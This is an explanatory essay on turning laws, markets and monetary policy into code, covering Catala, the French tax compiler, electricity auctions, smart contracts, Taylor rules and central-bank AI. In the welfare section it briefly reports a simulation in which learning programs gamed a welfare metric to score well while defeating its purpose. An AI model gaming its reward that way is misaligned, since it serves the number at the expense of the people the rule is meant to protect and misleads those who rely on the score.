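Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested this with students at West Point, the American military academy. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), they asked 52 programmers to write software that would find speeding offences in driving data and issue tickets. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and the programmers also received the speed limits along the route. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), quoting the paper, reports that one group had to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent. A third worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed. All three groups had two weeks.

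Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that programmers given the same data from a single commute of about an hour wrote programs that issued anything from no speeding tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver spends two minutes at 57 miles an hour where the limit is 55, one programmer could count 120 offences and another a single long one. A third could count none by allowing a tolerance of five miles an hour, as many police officers do. If the driver dips below the limit halfway through, the second programmer also has to decide whether speeding up again is a new offence. The data gave a reason to allow some tolerance, because on hilly ground the car went over the limit with its cruise control set exactly to it.

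Part of the spread arose because Shay and her colleagues had given the groups different aims. The programmers were also students without legal training. But a ministry that hands a statute to a contractor may well be in a similar position, and a speed limit is about as clear as a law can be. Shay and her colleagues concluded that someone with rule-making authority needs to decide even seemingly minor details. When asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, the programmers said no, except for one who would accept if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

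Later studies tried to improve the translation by adding legal expertise. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, had legally trained participants convert parts of Australia's Copyright Act into executable code, and proposed a method for checking the code's fit with the law as well as its technical validity. *ICAIL 2021*, a report from a conference on AI and law, describes an experiment in which three specialists encoded the same legislation. The similarity of their rules rose from 16% to 38% after cleaning. These figures are rough, because there were only three participants and there is no standard way to measure similarity. They also don't mean that the programs would disagree on most cases, since quite different rules can give the same answers. *Cod(e)ifying The Law* reports on individuals and teams from computer science and law who were recruited to build a tool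 that tells laypeople whether a statute applies to them. Its preliminary finding was that these experts also varied considerably in how they understood the text. It seems that lawyers can improve a translation, but that experts will still translate the same law in different ways, as Hart would have expected.

### Writing exceptions as exceptions

In the French agencies that Merigoux and colleagues examined, lawyers turn the statute into a detailed specification in ordinary language, and programmers then turn the specification into code, often without looking at the statute again. In interviews, staff at one large agency said that the specification was often insufficient or ambiguous, so programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers also had to write the test cases, and tight budgets limited the number and quality of these.

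Merigoux and colleagues worked with lawyers to design Catala, a programming language for turning statutes into programs. In a Catala file, each paragraph of the statute appears in its original wording, with its code directly underneath. A lawyer can compare the two line by line, and when parliament amends a paragraph, the programmer knows which code to change.

The language also has a special way of handling exceptions. Most programming languages make the programmer list the special cases first and the general case last, while statutes usually do the reverse. Catala keeps the order of the statute. Behind the scenes, it turns each rule into the form

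⟨ exceptions | condition : result ⟩

and looks at the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, it gives the answer. If none applies and the condition holds, the general result stands. If two or more apply, the program stops and reports a conflict. Exceptions can have exceptions of their own, which is what the child benefit needs. The general result is 200 euros. An income above 1,500 is an exception that reduces it to zero, and a disabled child in a household with up to 2,500 is an exception to that exception.

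Suppose parliament later adds that a family with three or more children receives 250 euros whatever its income. A family with three children, one of them disabled, and an income of 1,800 euros now falls under two exceptions, one for 200 euros and one for 250. A chain of tests would apply whichever exception it checked first, and probably nobody would notice. If the programmer has given neither exception priority, Catala stops, and someone with authority can decide what parliament meant. Stopping is an advantage only if the agency finds the conflict before the family is waiting for its money. The tool in *CUTECat* helps by generating test cases from the conditions in a Catala program, so testers don't have to think of every combination.

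The method is slow. Merigoux, his colleagues and their legal partners needed four two-hour sessions to encode about 15% of Section 121, though that part contains the section's most important exceptions. They think a small team could encode the whole American tax code in a few years, which seems optimistic given how little of it they had finished.

Merigoux and colleagues also tested whether lawyers can read the code. They showed eighteen law students in Paris, none of whom had ever programmed, the code for the opening of Section 121, in which they had secretly reversed a comparison sign. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Five of those seven had missed the error, which made the program test for the opposite of what the statute requires. The researchers call this result very encouraging after a two-hour introduction,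 and perhaps it is for beginners working with an unfamiliar tax system. Still, an agency would be unwise to rely on a lawyer's reading alone.

### Inside the French tax computer

France has tried to make its rules executable in two ways. One is OpenFisca, free software written in Python that recalculates French taxes and benefits. A government agency began it because the official system was opaque, and several public simulators now run on it. A family can use it to estimate what it will receive, and a researcher can change a tax rate and see who gains. However, its results are not legally binding, and it doesn't cover every unusual case.

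To try out Catala, Merigoux and colleagues encoded the French family benefits, which come from 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders. They compared their results with the official simulator on a set of test cases and found no differences. They then read the OpenFisca code behind the simulator and found a difference that hadn't shown up in the tests. The income cap doesn't apply to families with a single child in the overseas territories, but OpenFisca didn't account for this, and none of the test cases included such a family. The project corrected the error after they reported it.

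The French tax authority (the DGFiP) makes the binding calculation of income tax with a system it has maintained since 1990. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) reconstructed this system in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*. The authority writes its tax rules in its own language, M, and the 2018 edition had 92,000 lines. It published most of them after public pressure. But since 1995 the system has also included handwritten C code, which runs the rules several times for households whose returns involve more than one year. The authority kept this code, which had grown to 35,000 lines, secret because it feared that people might exploit security flaws. As a result, citizens could not reproduce their own tax bills from the published rules.

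Merigoux and colleagues needed more than a year to work out what the published rules meant, partly because of how M treats blank boxes. In a simplified example from their paper, households with more than two children get a tax break of 20% of the tax owed or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger, and all others get the minimum. The code tests whether "CHILDRENCOUNT + 0" is greater than 2, because adding 0 turns a blank into a zero in M. Without the "+ 0", comparing a blank with 2 would produce another blank, and the whole tax break would be blank too. Subtracting that blank from the tax later would leave the tax unchanged, so a childless taxpayer who left the box empty, as most would, would lose the minimum break.

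M also rounds positive amounts in its own way, by adding 0.50005 instead of the usual 0.5 before dropping the decimals. An amount of 100.49996 euros therefore becomes 101 rather than 100. Merigoux and colleagues worked this out only by studying the code that the authority's system generates. The difference changes a taxpayer's amount by at most one euro at that step, but anyone who wants to reproduce the official result has to know about it.

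The new program, Mlang, replaces the secret C code with a short, readable language. It gave the same results as the old system on all 476 usable test cases that the authority's lawyers had written by hand. Because these covered a limited range of households, Merigoux and colleagues also used a program to generate more. It produced about 30,000, which they reduced to 275 that exercised many more parts of the code. By the time of the paper, these had revealed bugs only in Mlang. The matching results are strong evidence that Mlang copies the old program faithfully, but they don't show that either program follows the statute. If a programmer misread the tax code in 1997, Mlang would reproduce the mistake, though people outside the authority could now find it. When the paper appeared, the authority had approved Mlang and begun moving its production system to it.

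### Should governments publish rules as code?

The French case helps to explain the appeal of "rules as code", the proposal that governments should publish an official, executable version of suitable rules alongside the text. James Mohun and Alex Roberts set out the idea in *Cracking the Code*, a 2020 report for the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries. New Zealand was an early centre of interest. A 2018 blog post, *Food for thought found on Twitter about "legislation as code"*, relays the case made by a supporter there, who argues that people should get consistent answers about their tax, pension or parental leave, and that they can't be bound by law they can't find. The supporter also says that code lets officials model a policy before they adopt it, but that computers should not make every judgement. The post's own example is a team that put a year of New Zealand law on GitHub,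 a site where programmers share code and suggest changes to it. This makes the law easier to find and discuss, but doesn't make it executable.

Experience with Catala gives another reason to encode a statute while it is still a bill. Encoding forces people to notice gaps, which legislators can then fill before the vote. An agency that starts programming after the vote can only guess or wait for an amendment.

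Lawyers' first objection concerns which version has authority when the text and the official code disagree. If the code prevails, the programmers have legislated, and few members of parliament could have read what they voted for. It seems clearly better for the text to prevail, so that the code is only the government's reading and a court can overrule it, but this gives up some of the certainty that makes the proposal attractive. Leaving everything in prose doesn't avoid the problem. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) observe in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* that when people write a law in ordinary language and intend software to enforce it, the coder has to choose among interpretations. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes s(LAW), a language meant to make that choice visible by returning several answers where the law is ambiguous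 or gives officials discretion. It would show that the grandmother's pension has more than one possible amount, although the agency would still have to pay one of them.

In the subtitle of the chapter *Code-Driven Law*, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2020) raises another objection, "freezing the future and scaling the past". A court can read an old word in a new way when circumstances change, but a program keeps applying the reading its programmers had in mind, and to everybody at once. Governments can update their code, as the French authority does every year. The worry is about cases nobody anticipated, in which a judge would have found a reason to depart from the usual reading but the program still applies it.

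*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), a later paper by the four researchers behind the speed-limit experiment, argues that some inefficiency in enforcement is worth keeping. It argues that legislators write many laws on the unspoken assumption that enforcement will be patchy and officials lenient, so a machine that catches every offence makes the law harsher than they intended. The paper therefore proposes that whenever a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should preserve or add human judgement at another. Red-light cameras already make a small allowance of this kind, since they often ignore cars that enter within 0.1 to 0.2 seconds of the light turning red. The argument is persuasive for fines but weaker for benefits, because the claimant usually wants the rule applied in full, and an overworked clerk with discretion can as easily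 deny her the payment as preserve it.

### Language models as translators

Translating law into code by hand takes so much skilled labour that researchers have long wanted to automate it. Language models can now write code from ordinary prose. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn the data-breach notification laws of 13 American states into Python. Nearly all the output compiled, meaning a computer could accept it as valid code, and it scored highly for correctness. The code was meant to preserve the structure of the laws, including their wording and cross-references, so that engineers could search and analyse them. This is useful for a company that wants to know its duties in each state, but it is easier than calculating what each household should receive.

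Models have done worse when the code has to reach a legal conclusion. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested several models on expressing legal reasoning as code for a solver, a program that checks whether statements are logically consistent. So much of the code was faulty that the researchers sent it back to the models with the error messages and asked for repairs. After the repairs, none of the output from Anthropic's model Claude was invalid, but 25.5% of its classifications were wrong. Code can therefore run without errors and still get the law wrong. The figure comes from one format and one kind of task, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model would miscalculate a child benefit.

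*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes such failures in detail, though on a tiny scale. A model from January 2024 translated four legal statements into code. In three of the four cases, the code ran and people accepted it as correct, but it was wrong. For a statement about a satellite and the International Space Station, the code measured distance along the Earth's surface, using a function that gives a distance of zero between a point on the ground and another 400 kilometres above it. The model also left time out of its code unless someone explicitly asked for it, although nearly every legal rule applies from some date or for some period. In a warm-up exercise, it called a function that doesn't exist, which did little harm because the code failed at once.

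According to the paper, newer models should translate better, and both GPT-4o and the January 2024 model are well behind the best systems of 2026. If newer models make fewer errors, the remaining ones would be harder to find, since people check less carefully when a tool is nearly always right. The paper recommends that models propose the code and humans check it against test cases. For the child benefit, this check works only if one test case is a family with a disabled child and an income of 1,800 euros, and if the person who writes that case knows the answer should be 200.

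## How far do markets and money already run on encoded rules?

The programs that calculate taxes and benefits apply amounts that a legislature has already fixed. In some markets, a program also works out the price. Wholesale electricity is the clearest case, since supply has to match demand from moment to moment and a committee could not set prices that often.

### Electricity dispatch

In an illustrative electricity market, three power plants can each supply 50 megawatts (MW) for the next hour. Plant A offers its power at 20 dollars per megawatt-hour, plant B at 40 and plant C at 90. The market operator's program accepts the cheapest offers first until it has covered demand. The most expensive offer it accepts sets the price paid to every plant that runs.

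| Demand | Plant A | Plant B | Plant C | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | 50 | 30 | 0 | 40 dollars |
| 120 MW | 50 | 50 | 20 | 90 dollars |
| 160 MW | 50 | 50 | 50 | no offer can set it |

At 80 MW, customers pay 3,200 dollars for the hour. At 120 MW they pay 10,800, more than three times as much, because plant C's price now applies to the power from A and B too. Paying each plant's owner only the price they asked for might not save money, because plant A's owner would then ask for more than 20 dollars, just as a bidder who pays her own bid offers less than the machine is worth to her. With a single price, A's owner gains nothing by asking for more as long as another plant sets the price.

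When demand reaches 160 MW, all three plants run at full power and still fall 10 MW short. The operator cuts some customers off, and the program uses a price that regulators chose in advance, say 5,000 dollars per MWh. The 150 MW delivered then cost 750,000 dollars for the hour. Regulators try to set this price near what an hour without power costs customers, so that factories have a reason to shut down and investors have a reason to build plants that run only on the worst days. Regulators can't work out the right price from the plants' offers, and it was bitterly disputed in Texas after the blackouts of February 2021.

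Real dispatch programs also account for how much power the lines can carry. Suppose all 80 MW of demand is in a city, and the line from plant A can carry only 20 MW. The program then takes 20 MW from A, 50 from B and 10 from C. The price is 90 dollars in the city and 20 at A's end of the line. The 70-dollar difference is the line's shadow price, the amount one more megawatt of capacity would save.

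Many electricity markets run the auction a day ahead and settle the differences in real time. If plant B sells 30 MW for one hour tomorrow at 40 dollars per megawatt-hour and then breaks down, it has to buy that power back at the real-time price. If that price is 90 dollars, it loses 1,500 dollars, which gives its owner a good reason to promise only what the plant can deliver.

### What the auctions saved

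American utilities used to decide which of their plants would run. Between 1999 and 2012, 60 of the country's 98 local control areas handed that decision to auctions of this kind, in 15 overnight switches. *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (Cicala 2022) uses the staggered dates to estimate the savings. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in costs in areas that switched with the change over the same period in areas that did not. If costs fell from 100 to 90 in the areas that switched and from 100 to 96 elsewhere, the estimated saving from the auctions would be 6.

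Trade between areas complicates this. An area that shuts its own plants and imports power appears to save the entire cost of generating it, even though plants elsewhere burn fuel to supply it. Cicala therefore used hourly data to calculate two quantities without tracing where the power went: the extra cost of running expensive plants while cheaper ones stood idle, and the gains from trading power between areas. The extra cost fell by 16% and the gains from trade rose by 55%. Together these changes cut production costs by about 5%, whereas ignoring trade would have suggested 8%. The American Economic Association's summary, *Market failures vs. regulatory shortcomings* (2022), puts the saving at $3 billion to $5 billion a year.

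Cicala told the association that the setting was like a little laboratory for comparing a market economy with a centrally planned one. The comparison is unusual because both sides used central dispatch programs. The utilities' programs relied on engineers' estimates of what each plant cost to run, while the auctions used offers from owners who would lose money if they got them wrong. The auctions also covered a much larger area, so a cheap plant could replace an expensive one across a boundary that had blocked the trade. The result supports both Hayek's view of where the information is and Lange's belief that a computer can find the prices.

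The estimate covers the cost of producing electricity from existing plants. It excludes any effect on which plants investors build, and it is a poor guide to customers' bills. In the three-plant example with 80 MW of demand, suppose the owner of plant A falsely claims that half of it has broken down. The program then has to use 5 MW from plant C, which raises the price from 40 dollars to 90. Plant A sells half as much but earns 1,750 dollars above its costs instead of 1,000. The cost of producing the power rises by 750 dollars, while the customers' bill rises by 4,000. A study of production costs would include the 750 dollars, so Cicala's estimated saving is already net of any production costs that such tricks added. It would not include the other 3,250 dollars, which is a transfer from customers to plant owners.

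### An exchange that consists of a formula

Unlike an electricity auction, some exchanges on blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep in step, don't need people to submit offers. Instead, people trade with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them under set conditions. The contract holds a pool of two assets and trades with anyone at a price that depends only on what is in the pool. *About constant-product automated market makers* (Conrad, Méroué and Vinciguerra, 2023) reports that Hayden Adams proposed the best-known example, Uniswap, in 2017 and that it opened on the Ethereum blockchain in 2018.

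Suppose the pool holds 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 200,000 dollars (in practice, tokens that track the dollar). The rule is that the product of the two amounts must stay the same after every trade, ignoring fees. Here the product is 20,000,000. A customer who wants 10 ether would leave 90 in the pool, so the dollars have to rise to

20,000,000 / 90 = 222,222.

She therefore pays about 22,222 dollars. The price starts at 2,000 dollars per ether, the ratio of the two reserves, and rises with each bit of ether she takes, reaching about 2,469 by the end. Buying in smaller steps doesn't reduce the total. The first five ether cost 10,526 dollars and the next five cost 11,696, which again adds up to 22,222. Conrad and colleagues prove that the total is the same however she splits the trade.

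The contract has no information about prices elsewhere, so traders supply it by looking for a profit. If ether still costs 2,000 dollars on other exchanges, somebody can buy 10 ether there for 20,000 dollars, sell them to the pool for 22,222 dollars and restore the original balance. *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (2019) shows mathematically that such trades keep the pool close to the outside price under common market conditions, and uses a large simulation to suggest that the arrangement is stable in many of those conditions. The pool needs an outside market with enough trading for its price to follow.

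People who deposit assets in the pool pay for this correction. Suppose the outside price rises to 2,420 dollars. Traders pay the pool 20,000 dollars for about 9.1 ether, which is worth 22,000 dollars elsewhere. The depositors' assets are now worth 440,000 dollars, but they would have 442,000 if they had kept their ether and dollars out of the pool. Fees on each trade are supposed to make up the difference, and whether they do depends on how much people trade and how far the price moves.

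Unlike the electricity auction, the formula always gives a price, however absurd. Buying 99 of the 100 ether would cost 19.8 million dollars.

### Loans without a loan officer

Other smart contracts lend money. They cannot check a borrower's income or take her to court, so they require collateral worth more than the loan. In a hypothetical case, a woman deposits 10 ether, priced at 2,000 dollars each, and borrows 12,000 dollars. The contract has a liquidation threshold of 80%, so her debt may not exceed 80% of the value of her collateral. She reaches the threshold when ether falls to 1,500 dollars.

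To apply the threshold, the contract uses the price of ether from an oracle, a data feed that supplies smart contracts with outside information. If the oracle reports 1,480 dollars, the collateral is worth 14,800 dollars, and 80% of that is 11,840, less than she owes. The contract now lets anyone repay part of her debt and take some of her ether at a discount, here 5%. A stranger repays 6,000 dollars and receives ether worth 6,300. The woman is left with a debt of 6,000 dollars and collateral worth 8,500, so the loan is safe again, but the sale has cost her 300 dollars.

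A smart contract runs only when somebody sends it an instruction, so the discount rewards people for watching other people's loans around the clock. The gap between 80% and 100% gives them time to act. If ether fell below 1,200 dollars before anyone acted, the collateral would no longer cover the debt and the lenders would lose money. A higher threshold would let the woman borrow more but leave the lenders a smaller safety margin.

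A bank manager might have telephoned her, learned that her salary would arrive the next day, and waited. The contract sells at 1,480 dollars even if the price is back at 1,600 an hour later, and it would do the same if the oracle had reported the wrong price. The choice of oracle therefore matters as much as the threshold. A constant-product pool can serve as the oracle, but a single purchase of 10 ether moved the price in the example by almost a quarter, so a lender who relied on one small pool would take a serious risk. Large waves of liquidations can also push the price down and trigger more liquidations.

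### Money by formula

Bitcoin's issuance is simpler than any of these. Roughly every ten minutes a computer in the network adds a block of transactions to the record and receives new coins. The reward was 50 bitcoin per block at the start, in 2009, and it halves after every 210,000 blocks, or about four years. The total therefore approaches

210,000 × 50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 21 million.

The schedule does not respond to demand, so if demand for bitcoin doubles, no additional coins are issued and only the price adjusts. Bitcoin's value is therefore very hard to predict, even though its supply is known in advance. Some later currencies instead used formulas to try to keep their value steady. One of these, TerraUSD, collapsed in 2022.

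Decades earlier, the American economist Milton Friedman wanted to constrain the dollar in a similar way. He thought that the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, had made the Great Depression worse through its misjudgements, and that its decisions took effect too late and too unpredictably to steady the economy. He proposed that the quantity of money should grow by the same percentage every year, regardless of economic conditions. Inflation roughly equals the growth of money, plus the growth in how often people spend it, minus the growth of output. If money grows by 4% a year, output grows by 3%, and spending habits stay the same, prices rise by about 1%. But if people become nervous and each dollar changes hands 3% less often, prices fall by about 2% under the same rule. Spending habits turned out to be much less steady than the proposal required. Someone also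 has to decide what counts as money, such as whether to include savings accounts, just as someone has to decide what counts as income for a child benefit.

In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a rule that reacts to the economy. It sets the central bank's interest rate as

rate = inflation + 2 + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap.

The output gap is the percentage by which production exceeds what the economy can sustain. The first 2 is the assumed normal interest rate after inflation, and the second is the inflation target. With inflation at 4% and an output gap of 1%, the rule gives 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5%. If inflation rises to 5%, the rate rises to 9%, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for higher inflation.

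Anyone can do this arithmetic, but two of its inputs are estimates. Nobody can observe the output gap, and economists often revise their estimates of it years later. If they revise it from 1% to −1%, the rate should have been 6.5%. The rule can also produce a rate that no central bank could use. With no inflation and production 6% below its sustainable level, it prescribes −2%, but people would rather hold cash than pay to keep money in a bank.

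### Rules against discretion

A published rule lets firms and households work out how the central bank will react before they sign a mortgage or a wage agreement. The Cato Institute, a think tank, has long favoured such rules. Its *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* points out that early in 2026 the Fed saw no chance that it would raise its rate that year, and that by November it was about to do so for the second time. This is embarrassing for the Fed, but it is a weaker argument for rules than it seems, because the rate set by a Taylor rule would also have moved as inflation changed. Such a rule makes the Fed's reaction to inflation predictable, but this helps people only as much as they can predict inflation itself.

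The argument from political pressure is stronger. Governments like low interest rates before elections. President Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election, and *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) describes his tapes as the only well-documented record of a president doing this directly. A president can't pressure a formula this way. A government could still pressure whoever estimates the output gap or revises the formula, but that would at least be easier to notice than a private conversation.

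Defenders of discretion point to events that the formula doesn't account for. On 15 March 2020 the Fed cut its rate by a full percentage point at an emergency meeting because of the pandemic. The published figures for inflation and output still reflected an economy in which restaurants and airports were full. A Taylor rule would therefore have prescribed little change, while the committee could act on the news. Probably no rule based on official statistics could have reacted in time, and this seems to be a good reason to let somebody override the rule.

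In practice central banks use rules as a reference, and committees still vote on interest rates. The slides *Central banking models in times of uncertainty* (2026) describe a model, related to the European Central Bank's (ECB's) own, in which a Taylor rule sets the interest rate. Economists can then simulate what an oil shock would do without guessing how a committee would vote.

### What central banks use AI for

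In November 2026 Sebastian Mallaby argued in the New York Times that "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come". In *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve*, Fitzgerald (2026) welcomed the essay and Mallaby's name for the system, Milton.

Central banks have been much more cautious. According to Reuters' *Central banks must prepare for profound impact of AI, BIS says* (2024), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves as a bank and research centre for central banks, wanted them to use AI to monitor the economy but not to replace people in setting interest rates. In a later report to the G20, *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), the BIS expects most central banks to use AI first as a "copilot" for staff, and says autonomous agents could later take over narrowly defined tasks. The report gives two reasons for keeping people in charge. Accurate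 machine-learning models are often hard to explain, which is awkward when a central bank has to tell the public why it expects inflation to rise. Language models also state falsehoods confidently, and the BIS doubts that developers can fully prevent this.

The ECB has gone further than most descriptions of copilots suggest, though only in forecasting. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has helped prepare the ECB's monetary policy decisions since the end of 2022. The model uses 60 indicators, such as wages and firms' expected selling prices. It grows many decision trees on past data, finds the episodes that most resemble the present, and gives a range for inflation instead of a single figure. If the official projection lies near the bottom of that range, inflation may well turn out higher than projected.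 This happened in the second and fourth quarters of 2025, when the model's range was mostly or entirely above the projection, and core inflation (which leaves out energy and food) came in 0.2 percentage points above the projection. Such a warning is useful to a committee, although two quarters are a short record and some of the people reporting it built the model.

Other central bankers have made similar distinctions. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's Bundesbank, thinks AI should support a central bank's mandate rather than replace it, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială obligă băncile centrale să regândească inflația și dobânzile*. Gazeta.ru's *Экономисты предупредили о возможных ошибках в изменениях ключевых ставок из-за ИИ* (2026) reports that Elvira Nabiullina, who heads Russia's central bank, considers AI's role in interest-rate decisions limited because it learns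 from old data, which are a poor guide while the structure of the economy is changing. AI itself may be causing such a change. The BIS bulletin *AI and the global economy* (2026) warns that the AI boom affects supply and demand at once and so blurs the signals that central banks rely on. That makes the output gap harder to estimate, whether a committee or a Taylor rule sets interest rates.

Having humans vote does not settle who is responsible for a decision when AI has increasingly shaped the information behind it, a question Mustacchi (2026) raises in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*.

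### Simulated rate-setters

Researchers have tested AI systems that set interest rates in simulated economies. Most use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The reward is usually the negative of a loss, and a simple loss adds the squared distance of inflation from 2% to the squared output gap. Inflation of 4% with a gap of 1% gives a loss of 4 + 1 = 5. Inflation of 3% with a gap of 2% gives 1 + 4 = 5, so the two outcomes earn the same reward. If the researcher doubles the weight on the output gap, the losses become 6 and 9. The weights therefore reflect a judgement about how to trade off unemployment against inflation, which the system cannot correct.

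*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports an experiment by Hinterlang and Tänzer, who built a model of the American economy from data for 1987 to 2007 and trained a program to set interest rates in it. Compared with common Taylor-type rules and the Fed's actual rates, a learned linear rule reduced the loss by more than 35%, and a more flexible one reduced it by 43%. These are large improvements, but the program was tested in the same model economy it was trained in, an advantage the Fed did not have. The data also end just before the financial crisis. Finally, the model is based on how people responded to the Fed, and they might respond differently if they knew a program was setting the rate.

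More sophisticated learning doesn't always help. In *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, Wang (2025) compared nine learning methods with a Taylor rule in another simulated economy. One of the simplest methods, which fills in a table of how well each interest-rate change worked in each situation, had the best average score. But its score varied a great deal from run to run (−615, give or take 310), and a central bank would care about the bad runs at least as much as the average.

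Kazinnik and Sinclair asked whether language models can reproduce the Fed's decisions. Their program simulates the twelve voting members of the committee that sets the Fed's interest rate. Each is a copy of GPT-4o given a real member's biography, recent statements and the economic data available at the time. The simulated members discuss the economy, state the rates they favour, then vote on the chair's proposal. Over 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026, the result differed from the real decision by an average of 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A simple Taylor rule was off by 39.6. Assuming that the rate would never change was off by only 12.6, because the Fed usually leaves it alone. On the 74 occasions when the Fed changed the rate, that assumption was off by 37.0 and the simulation by 12.8.

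GPT-4o's training data covers most of these decisions, and the model could state 97% of them when Kazinnik and Sinclair asked it directly. They argue that the simulation does not depend on this memory, because its error was about the same for the 22 meetings after the model's training ended as for earlier ones. The simulation also did worst at some of the most famous meetings, when bold moves mattered. In March 2020 it left the rate at 0.78% when the Fed cut almost to zero, and in 2022 it repeatedly raised the rate by half a point when the Fed raised it by three quarters.

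All these errors measure how far the program was from what the Fed did. If the Fed raised rates too late in 2022, a program that imitated it perfectly would have been too late as well. The program also received the Fed's actual previous rate before each meeting, so its earlier errors didn't carry over into later decisions.

The same simulation offers some evidence about political pressure. For July 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair had the president demand a cut of a full percentage point. When only the chair gave in, the other members voted the proposal down and the outcome hardly changed, partly because the program applies the median member's preferred rate whenever a proposal fails. When the demand was public, the final rate was about 10 basis points lower, because the members' own preferences had shifted even though the demand contained no economic information. Replacing a human committee with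 language models would therefore not necessarily bring the immunity to pressure that people want from a formula.

The committee's membership mattered far more. In a scenario with high inflation and rising unemployment, the researchers replaced four of the twelve members with historical policymakers who worried mainly about inflation, or with four who worried mainly about jobs. The economic data were the same, but the year-end rate differed by 168 basis points. Whoever wrote the personalities for an AI committee would have much of the discretion that Friedman wanted to abolish.

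### What people still choose

In each of these systems, people choose the parameters, decide which data to use, and either provide for emergencies or fail to.

| System | Parameters | Data source | When the rule has no good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity dispatch | Price during a shortage | Plants' offers, demand, limits of the wires | Regulators' price applies and the operator cuts off customers |
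| Constant-product exchange | The formula and the fee | The pool's own reserves | The price keeps rising |
| Collateralised loan | Threshold and discount | An oracle | Lenders bear the loss |
| Bitcoin issuance | First reward and halving interval | The number of blocks | Users would have to adopt different software |
| Taylor rule | Target, weights and normal interest rate | Official statistics and an estimated output gap | The committee decides |

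The people who set these values are often not the ones who depend on the result. A regulator sets the shortage price for households that have never heard of it. The threshold in a lending contract is often set by a vote of people who hold a tradable token, many of whom may never have borrowed from the contract. They vote through a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), which handles its funds and votes by smart contract. Public and private systems differ most in the emergency column. Electricity markets and central banks have staff on duty to step in when the formula fails, but if a lending contract sells a borrower's ether because of a false price, nobody may have the power to return it.

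## How can anyone tell whether an encoded rule serves human welfare?

Judging a shortage price or a liquidation threshold means comparing the gains and losses of many people. Economists do this with a social welfare function, a formula that combines their outcomes into a single ranking of social states.

### Three people, three formulas

Suppose that a ministry has to choose among three benefit rules for three people. The incomes, in thousands of euros a year, are illustrative.

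| Rule | Incomes | Sum | Product | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 90 | 120 | 18,000 | 10 |
| B | 25, 30, 45 | 100 | 33,750 | 25 |
| C | 30, 30, 33 | 93 | 29,700 | 30 |

Officials can agree on all these incomes and still disagree about which rule is best. Rule A is best if they add the incomes, B if they multiply them, and C if they look only at the lowest.

A euro adds the same amount to the sum whoever receives it. Under A, the richest person has 45,000 euros more than under B, while the other two have 25,000 less combined, so A has the higher sum. The utilitarian philosophers who made sums popular wanted to add up happiness rather than money. Since an extra euro usually adds more to a poor person's happiness than to a rich person's, a utilitarian could well prefer B or C.

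A given percentage change in income has the same effect on the product, whoever's income it is. Moving from B to C raises the lowest income by 20% but cuts the highest by about 27%, so the product falls. If one person has nothing, the product is zero however much the others have.

The lowest-income formula gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off. It ranks C above even a rule that would give the three people 29, 500 and 500. The idea is usually associated with the American philosopher John Rawls, although he applied it to a society's basic institutions rather than to single rules, and to more than income.

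The British economist Anthony Atkinson popularised a formula that puts all three judgements on one scale:

W = sum of *x*^(1−ε) / (1−ε),

where *x* is each person's income and ε (epsilon) expresses how much inequality matters. At ε = 0 this is the plain sum. At ε = 1 the formula switches to logarithms and ranks the rules as the product does, and as ε grows without limit it ranks them by the lowest income. An extra euro for someone on 30,000 euros counts 3^ε times as much as one for someone on 90,000, which means three times as much at ε = 1 and nine times at ε = 2. In the example, A wins at ε = 0, B wins at 0.5, 1 and 2, and C wins at 3. An official who picks 2 can therefore be asked whether she would really take nine euros from the richer person to give one to the poorer.

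None of these formulas accounts for how many hours each person works, or whether one of them is ill and has higher costs, but adding more factors creates problems too. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) proposes a single welfare number for societies that are automating work, calculated by multiplying scores for agency, wellbeing and economic stability. In Kandasamy's simulation, learning programs found a combination of high automation and low redistribution that scored well but defeated the number's purpose. He concludes that a government would have to enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, but any formula that multiplies its factors has this problem, because a large enough rise in one can make up for a fall in another.

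### What Arrow and Sen proved

A ministry that doesn't want to choose a formula could ask citizens to rank the options and then combine their rankings. Suppose that a town can afford a bus line, a clinic or a park:

- Nadia prefers the bus to the clinic and the clinic to the park.
- Tom prefers the clinic to the park and the park to the bus.
- Irene prefers the park to the bus and the bus to the clinic.

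Two of the three voters prefer the bus to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to the park, and two prefer the park to the bus. Majority voting has no winner here, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

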